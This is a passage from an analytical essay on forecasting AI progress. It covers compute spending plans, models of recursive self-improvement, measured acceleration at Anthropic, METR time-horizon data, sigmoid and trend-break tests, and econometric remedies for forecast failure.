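Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its own computing costs, which the press had reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute would keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them comes during the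 slowdown.

Such a delay may take time to appear. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust to a change in compute within months, while Redwood Research expects a lag of perhaps two or three years before AI progress slows. In the research equation, the adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly.

OpenAI has since raised the compute spending plan it presents to investors, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The company may not spend that much. The research firm Bernstein added up the contracts that OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according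 to Yang (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

A larger total doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in this model. Much of the money will pay for running models for customers, as OpenAI expects its revenue to grow almost tenfold over the same period. What matters is how fast research compute grows each year, and the only yearly figures available are second-hand. Instapundit's *Hey, Big Spender*, a blog post quoting a press report from April 2026, gives just over $25 billion for 2026, $121 billion for 2028 and slightly more for 2029, followed by a fall to below $100 billion in 2030. (The post has "million" for the last figure, evidently by mistake.)

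On those figures, research spending would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year until 2028. If a dollar also buys 35% more compute each year, research compute would grow about threefold a year, doubling every 260 days. In 2029, growth would drop below a factor of 1.5 a year, and doubling would take more than two years. So the newer plan still leads to a sharp slowdown at the end of the decade.

The starting point has changed more than the plans for research compute. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was already well ahead of the 207-day trend, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings beyond that. At 260 days per doubling, AI would reach it around November 2028, just as the planned growth in research compute ends and over four years earlier than the 2033 projection. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, AI would still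 be more than one doubling short of one month when compute growth slowed, and under the model it would not get there until well into the 2030s.

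## AI research done by AI as a cause of faster progress

People did nearly all the research behind the AI trends of the past decade. If AI systems take over a growing share of it, the process that produced those trends will change, and progress could be faster than the extrapolated trends, because better AI would speed up the research that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth, as von Foerster saw in world population. They add that friction usually slows such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

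This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the phrase for anything from AI helping a little to AI designing its successor alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, instead defines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stops growing.

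### When the loop sustains itself

In the research equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate c · E^λ · A^(−β), where E is the compute for experiments. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, so let the amount of AI labour be k · A. Putting this in place of E gives

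A′/A = c · k^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour, and progress fades.

Growth just above the threshold can take years to look different from growth just below it. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency initially triples each year. If λ is 1.2, the growth rate doubles after 2.3 years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 4.6 years. If λ is 0.95, the growth rate takes 18 years to halve, so a forecaster would mistake the trend for steady exponential growth.

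Published estimates of λ/β are close to this threshold. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues get 1, because under steady progress the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, and they put both at threefold a year. But estimates of efficiency growth vary enormously. The ratio would be 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and 0.37 if it grows 1.5-fold. Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

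As long as AI does only part of the research, the condition is

(λ/β) · s > 1

where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. In the fully automated case above, s is 1. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate today's value with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising the logarithm of efficiency by one unit adds about 6.5 points to the index, so with λ/β at 1, each point would have to make AI research 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is then at 0.6 of the required strength, and they conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

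A loop of 0.6 can still make progress much faster. If people and experiments add research effort at a rate x, the growth of A settles at

(λ/β) · x / (1 − (λ/β) · s)

which is 2.5 times what it would be without feedback. The paper's finding therefore doesn't conflict with evidence that AI is already speeding up research. It means that the extra speed would fade if the outside inputs stopped growing.

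The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, compared with the factor of 1.7 between 9% and 15%. Both figures depend on how much a more capable model adds to research, which nobody has measured well. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, one of his co-authors on the paper, call this the most uncertain relationship in the model and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

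### Experiments need compute

The main objection to the fully automated case is that researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips, and having more researchers doesn't increase the supply of chips. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but only last year's hardware, the researchers would wait a long time to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, raising an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is compute and the shares stay constant, then with a fixed number of chips, a 1% increase in labour adds only a third of a percent to research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration would then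 need λ/β above 3, which is higher than even the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth implies. If labour can't replace experiments at all, effort stops rising once the chips are fully used.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If an experiment that once took 1,000 chips now takes 100, a laboratory can run ten times as many, and the condition moves back towards λ > β. This holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones. Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests that some ideas need such large tests. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better than people do, but there is little evidence on that yet.

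The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI went from failing at simple sums to solving major open mathematical problems in about three years because mathematicians can check answers and models can practise endlessly. He thinks AI research has the same properties, and that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. But checking a proof takes very little compute, while checking a new training method can take thousands of chips, so 50 times as much labour could speed up progress by far less than that.

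There has been one direct attempt to estimate how far labour can replace compute in AI research, which Cunningham and his co-authors describe as inconclusive. They also expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, though gains there can be limited. If the code that runs a model's calculations already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency, for instance, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress might then speed up for a year or two and slow again as the easy parts approach their limits.

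### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

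Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a change in how a model judges the records could look like a change in the work. A share of work is also a poor guide to speed. Even if the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and people still chose the research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Naam reads OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as roughly flat, and concludes that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. That is a fair reading of the chart, but a system that needs occasional help can still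 save a researcher days.

A more independent test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further one percent improvement would take about 16 hours of human work. METR had six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. The contest measures discovery directly, but improving a design that people have already improved 78 times is probably harder than most of the work in a laboratory.

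### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion. Using data on both released and unreleased models, it found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

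METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but much less certain that AI did. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team spent 11 weeks on company data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and tentatively guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

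Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

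Employees' estimates are far higher than the measured acceleration. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are bad at judging their own productivity, but the latest estimate and the measured acceleration can both be roughly right. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the other half, the work overall would go only 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code.

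METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conflicts with the compute objection, but Anthropic withheld the supporting analysis. In METR's 2025 survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Acceleration by a factor of 1.9 at one company by 2026 suggests that those chances were too low, if the company's index tracks effective compute as the public ECI does.

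### Counting AI's help twice

The recent rate of progress already includes part of the boost from AI speeding up research. A forecaster who accepts METR's figures might count that part twice by taking the recent rate and adding a further boost for AI's effect on research.

Suppose that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed at Anthropic, where progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. AI then contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and progress without it would be 1.18 times the old rate. This means AI currently multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.6. If that multiplier later rises to 3, progress will be 1.18 × 3, or about 3.5 times the old rate. Multiplying the current rate by 3 instead gives 5.7 times the old rate, which is too high because it counts AI's current contribution twice.

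The period a trend is fitted to therefore matters a great deal. The doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured up to early 2025 reflects progress made with little help from AI. In a trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Later tools speed developers up, probably by more than the follow-up trial measured, because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. A trend fitted to 2026 models reflects much more help from AI.

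A straight trend can depend on AI doing more research each year. In the research equation, steady progress requires research effort to keep growing. If a company hires more slowly and AI labour makes up the difference, the trend stays straight, and extending it already assumes that AI's contribution will keep rising. A forecaster should raise the forecast to account for automation only if they expect that contribution to grow faster than it did over the period the trend covers.

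Faster research speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from research. If half of progress comes from growth in training compute and half from research, making research three times as fast only doubles the overall rate. With the same split, if overall progress became 1.9 times as fast with no change in compute growth, algorithms and data would be improving 2.8 times as fast as before.

### Telling a faster rate from an accelerating one

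At a constant rate of progress, the ECI gains the same number of points every year. More research help from AI can raise that rate without starting a runaway loop. In the research equation with λ/β at 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes algorithms twice as efficient as they would have been. If efficiency triples every year, that gain equals less than eight months of progress, and once it has been made, algorithms improve at the old rate again.

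Self-sustaining acceleration would differ from a one-time speedup because the rate of progress would keep rising. After a gain of 7 points in half a year, a one-time speedup might give 13 points in each of the next three half-years, while self-sustaining acceleration might give 9, 13 and 18. The one-time speedup gives the larger total over the first two of those half-years, so a forecaster needs later results to know which is happening.

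Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models are compatible with a single step up at Claude Mythos, and that only the unreleased models show a steeper line. He takes this as a sign that full automation may be less than a year away. But a steeper straight line has only one change of slope. The evidence for a runaway loop would be a second increase in slope while training compute and staff grew no faster than before.

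The price of compute could provide evidence of acceleration from outside the laboratories. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects this price to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, since each chip then does more valuable work. Forecasters also need results on work that is hard to check, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and his co-authors show that AI could accelerate at improving algorithms without accelerating at most economically valuable tasks. Acceleration on tasks with clear answers alone would be a reason to shorten timelines for automated AI research, but a much weaker reason to shorten them for AGI.

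## Telling a trend break from noise

A change in the rate of AI progress cannot be detected immediately, because every measurement of ability has some error. Until the change is larger than the error, the same data fit both a steady trend and a broken one. A forecaster who waits for certainty will therefore keep extending a trend after it has ended, but reacting too early risks mistaking noise for a break.

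### How little a sigmoid bends at first

A coming plateau is particularly hard to see. The standard sigmoid is the logistic curve,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

1 − y/K

so the logistic falls short of the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling that it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% lower. At 50%, the inflection point, it is half as high, or one doubling behind. Getting from 10% to 50% takes 3.2 doublings at the early rate, which is almost 22 months if the doubling time is 207 days.

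A single time horizon measurement is far too imprecise to reveal a 10% shortfall. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480, so a trend line that predicted 480 minutes would still be compatible with the measurement. With an interval this wide relative to the estimate, a logistic curve would have to fall 55% below its exponential before the interval excluded the exponential's prediction, and by then the logistic curve would be past its inflection point.

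A forecaster can learn more from measurements of several models than from one. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' measurement errors are largely correlated, so comparisons between models are more accurate than the separate intervals suggest. This partly answers the complaint in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though the later model is plainly better. But the forecaster also has to fit the exponential trend to the same data, and low recent points pull the fitted line down, which hides part of the shortfall.

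METR rejects a logistic fit partly because the estimated ceiling is very sensitive to small differences in the early data, a reason Gregory Lewis also gave.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, even though they have more data and know what causes an epidemic to grow. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to data from Spain's COVID-19 epidemic. While the epidemic was expanding, a slowdown in new infections could not be used to predict when they would peak, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to make them fall. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths diverged extremely fast. The same thing happened with artificial data that contained no errors, so better counting would not have helped. The paper concludes that forecasters can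 only give probabilities for the different outcomes.

### The Wharton sigmoid

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless looked for the inflection point in METR's data. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

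The Wharton logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error is about 5 minutes instead of 18. But this comparison favours the logistic curve because it uses error in minutes, the quantity that curve minimises. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes therefore affect the curve's fit a great deal and GPT-2's two seconds hardly at all. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error matters equally for every model. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

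Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They think continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

They also explain how growth could look exponential for years and then stop. In their more complex model,

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

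Here "base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step thinking, and each follows its own sigmoid over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Its error is 204, so it fits past data less closely than the simple sigmoid does.

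The paper includes a theorem about the product of many sigmoids. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each logistic factor grows at a steady rate until it nears its inflection point, then soon contributes almost nothing. With five equal factors, growth starts at five times the rate of a single one, drops to four times, then three, and stops only after the last factor flattens. For evenly spaced factors, the paper proves that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and more and more slowly until the last. After that, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

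Taken literally, the theorem predicts a gradual slowdown, but METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can produce an acceleration because of the 1 in the bracket. Reasoning adds almost nothing until developers learn how to train it, then raises the growth rate for a while. If progress came from factors like this, it would speed up with every new method and slow down in between, so neither an acceleration nor a slowdown would show the direction of the long-run trend.

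### What the miss refutes

The simple sigmoid is a logistic curve, so its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which falls on 6 June 2025. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

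Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, which was already above that ceiling. However, the estimate's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone could not rule out the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in the week the paper appeared, is stronger evidence. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours using the revised tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, which had raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, although its interval extends down to 5 hours. By April 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, but the true value is unlikely to be as low as 5.3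 hours.

These results refute the simple sigmoid, the first curve in Alexander's mock "Hall Of Fame". Progress was faster than both that curve and METR's seven-month doubling time implied. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, METR's trend predicted about 6.6 hours for Opus 4.6.

The miss doesn't refute the paper's broader claim that exponential progress depends on new breakthroughs and will end if they stop. Developers may have found another breakthrough in 2026, or reasoning may have had more gains left to give. But almost any data would fit this claim until someone specifies which method is about to stop producing gains, and when.

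The more complex model puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026. METR's horizons are too unreliable at that level to test this, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how easily a forecaster could have been misled that summer. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives a best score of 161.7 on 23 April 2026 and 162.5 on 9 June, with nothing higher by the start of August. At 14 points a year, the score should have risen by almost four points in that time. It rose by less than one, as it might have if reasoning had reached its limits when the model predicted. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, about a point above the trend. The apparent plateau came partly from an unusually good model in April and partly from the irregular timing of releases.

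### A faster rate since 2024

The larger change in the recent data is an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Two joined lines fit these scores better than a single line, with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, an increase of 85% that Epoch rounds to 90%. Epoch also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

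METR's doubling time also depends on the period. Kwa and colleagues measured 207 days with models up to early 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these later estimates, in days:

| Models released from | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the top row use their original results.)

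The choice of period strongly affects the estimated growth rate. A doubling time of 207 days means 3.4-fold growth a year, 131 days means 6.9-fold and 89 days means 17-fold. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a one-month horizon is mid-2029, but using only models from 2024 and 2025 moves it to around 2027. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth at tenfold a year based on the new figures, a doubling time of about 110 days. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

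The acceleration is probably real. The interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, well below 196. But METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, and Kwa and colleagues said they had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models. The periods also overlap, so the three rows aren't independent measurements.

A change in doubling time from 207 to 89 days should become visible fairly soon, because it adds 2.3 doublings a year. If the growth rate changed suddenly, the new trend would move outside an interval as wide as GPT-5's after about half a year. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the doubling time went from 207 to 180 days, the two trends would be only a quarter of a doubling apart after a year.

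### Testing for a break without choosing the answer

Statisticians have formal tests for a change in a trend. In the version that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, the researcher names a possible break date before looking at the data. They fit one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the periods before and after the date, and compare the squared errors:

F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k))

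S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. There are n data points, and each line has k coefficients (two, for a slope and an intercept). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

The test gives too many false alarms if the researcher picks the date after seeing where the series bends. Suppose they try 20 dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the trials were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. The economist Donald Andrews derived a correction in 1993. When one coefficient may change and the researcher searches the middle 70% of a long series, the largest F has to exceed about 9 instead of 3.8.

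Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach in 1998 to series with several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total error, then tests whether adding another break would improve the fit by more than chance would. It also gives a confidence interval for each date. The method needs enough data points between breaks to estimate each slope, and AI datasets rarely have that many.

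Epoch AI's data favour a trend break but don't prove one. Epoch tried 5,000 possible break dates on 17 record scores. According to its reported fit statistics, allowing a bend removes about 42% of the squared error around a single straight line, which gives an F statistic of about 10. That is far above the threshold of 4.6 for a date chosen in advance, but only slightly above Andrews's threshold of roughly 9 for a date found by searching. Andrews's threshold is also only a rough guide, because he derived it for long series without a trend. When Epoch resampled its data, the bent line beat the straight one about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra coefficients.

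The size and date of the acceleration are even less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals put the acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, after that interval ends, but they could still be the cause. Epoch fits two lines that have to meet, so the fit can't show a sudden jump. If there was one, the best-fitting line would start to climb before it.

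All these tests can also find breaks that don't exist. They usually assume that a series returns to its line after a shock. If AI progress is closer to Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the series can drift from a straight line for years with no change in the underlying rate. Testing period-to-period changes instead of levels avoids much of this problem, but those changes are noisy, and 17 points give a test little power.

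A better safeguard is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves this way, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the early results and compared its predictions with the results from the next six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process. On the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a single straight line predicted clearly worse than separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which did best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

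This is stronger evidence than the 5,000-date search, because a known change in training methods separates the two groups. But the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose this split. Other accelerating curves predicted almost as accurately, so a forecaster can't use the test to determine whether progress has settled at a new constant rate or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

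All the accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. The finding also depends on the scale, because "twice as fast" only makes sense if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the index. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that it does, and compares the ECI to IQ scores, where the distance between points depends on modelling assumptions. This is a good reason not to read the 2024 break as intelligence growing twice as fast, though it matters less to someone who only wants to predict the next ECI score.

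### Breaks made by the measure

A trend can also appear to break because researchers change how they measure it. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Between these two models, the doubling time is about 160 days on the original tasks and 109 on the revised set. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

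In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical method. A penalty term had made the fitted curves of success against task length too shallow, which raised the estimated 50% horizons of strong models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. If it lowered the newest models' horizons by 20% and left those from two years earlier unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 93. The error therefore affected the estimated horizons much more than the apparent acceleration.

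The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR's set has about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the long end of a strong model's curve. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted a similar shortage in the original set, which had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell.

As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% further into the range where there are hardly any tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

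Other reasonable choices matter just as much. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and using only the private ones lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from excluding RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. People completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the rest. The longest times in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks. To estimate this effect, METR added noise to the task times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With that adjustment and only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. METR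 warns against relying on this number, but it is 55% below the original estimate, a bigger gap than the one between a logistic and its exponential at the inflection point.

Most of these alternatives lower the horizons of the newest models more than those of older models, so part of the measured acceleration may come from the method. Their estimates mostly stay within METR's published intervals. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

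METR's formula also assumes every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 of their measures, the flexible curve was better than a straight line at predicting results not used in the fitting. Using the curve changed the estimated horizons most for systems in the 2-to-15-minute range, mainly from the GPT-4 era.

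A flat stretch like this can produce a false break, because even if ability improves steadily, the true horizon will jump from a few minutes to half an hour and then grow more slowly again. The leading models crossed this stretch between 2023 and 2024, but that doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's published figures, because METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian find that those figures match their direct estimates of ability almost exactly, apart from the choice of units, so METR's chart is a better record of ability than of how long a task AI can do. They don't dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially.

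Nobody knows how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they grow longer than 30 hours. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult than day-long ones, steady improvement will raise the horizon from a day to a week almost at once. If they are much more difficult, the horizon will stall even though AI systems keep improving at the same rate.

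## Revising a forecast after a trend fails

Economists have often had to revise forecasts after trends broke, most painfully in 2008, when models that fitted decades of data failed to predict the recession. They call it forecast failure when a forecast's errors become much larger than its past record suggested. Their methods for dealing with it apply fairly well to AI timelines, although AI forecasters have far less data and look much further ahead.

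### Shifts in the average

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit" in forecast failure. A location shift is a change in the average around which a series moves, such as its level or its usual growth rate. In their account, omitting a relevant variable matters less because, although it makes a model less precise, the model's past errors already show how imprecise it is.

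Suppose a forecaster models yearly growth as

y = μ + β · (z − z̄)

where μ is average growth, z is some influence such as investment, z̄ is its average, and β is the strength of its effect. If β changes, the forecasts will be too high in some years and too low in others, but the errors will still average zero. If μ changes, the forecasts will keep missing on the same side until the forecaster re-estimates it. A run of errors in one direction is therefore the main warning sign. With independent errors, four in a row on the same side happen by chance one time in eight.

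Whether a break occurs also depends on the statistical model. A model with a term that switches on at the right date fits the same data without a break. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models and other AI models work this way.

Clements and Hendry discuss two simple remedies, restarting the forecast from the latest value and differencing the series. Let y be the logarithm of METR's time horizon, counted in doublings, and let T be the latest period. A line with intercept a and slope b gives these forecasts for the next period:

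- fitted line: a + b · (T + 1)
- restarted from the latest value: y(T) + b
- differenced: y(T) + (y(T) − y(T−1))

If the horizon jumps one doubling above the line and stays there, the fitted line will be one doubling too low in every later period, but the restarted forecast will miss only once. If the growth rate changes too, the restarted forecast will keep missing because it still uses the old slope. The differenced forecast takes both the level and the growth from the latest data, so it adapts within a couple of periods. Neither remedy predicts a break; they only stop the forecaster from repeating the error after one.

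The price is extra noise. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation s, and the line itself is accurate, the errors of the three forecasts have standard deviations of s, 1.4s and 2.4s. For a differenced forecast k periods ahead, the figure is

s · √(1 + (k + 1)² + k²)

which is 6.5s at four periods. METR's interval for GPT-5 implies that s is about half a doubling. If a forecaster differences half-yearly measurements to look two years ahead, measurement error alone will contribute more than three doublings, or roughly a factor of ten. The errors of METR's measurements are correlated, which reduces this, but the difference between two recent models is still a poor basis for a long forecast.

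In later work, Clements, Hendry and a colleague tested these remedies on British data. Conventional models made large errors in forecasting economic growth between 2008 and mid-2011, while the same models with either remedy showed no significant failure. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, even though output fell by 6%. The conventional models predicted unemployment well, and the remedies made those forecasts slightly worse. A forecaster who always restarts from the latest value gives up some accuracy in normal times to avoid a long run of errors after a break.

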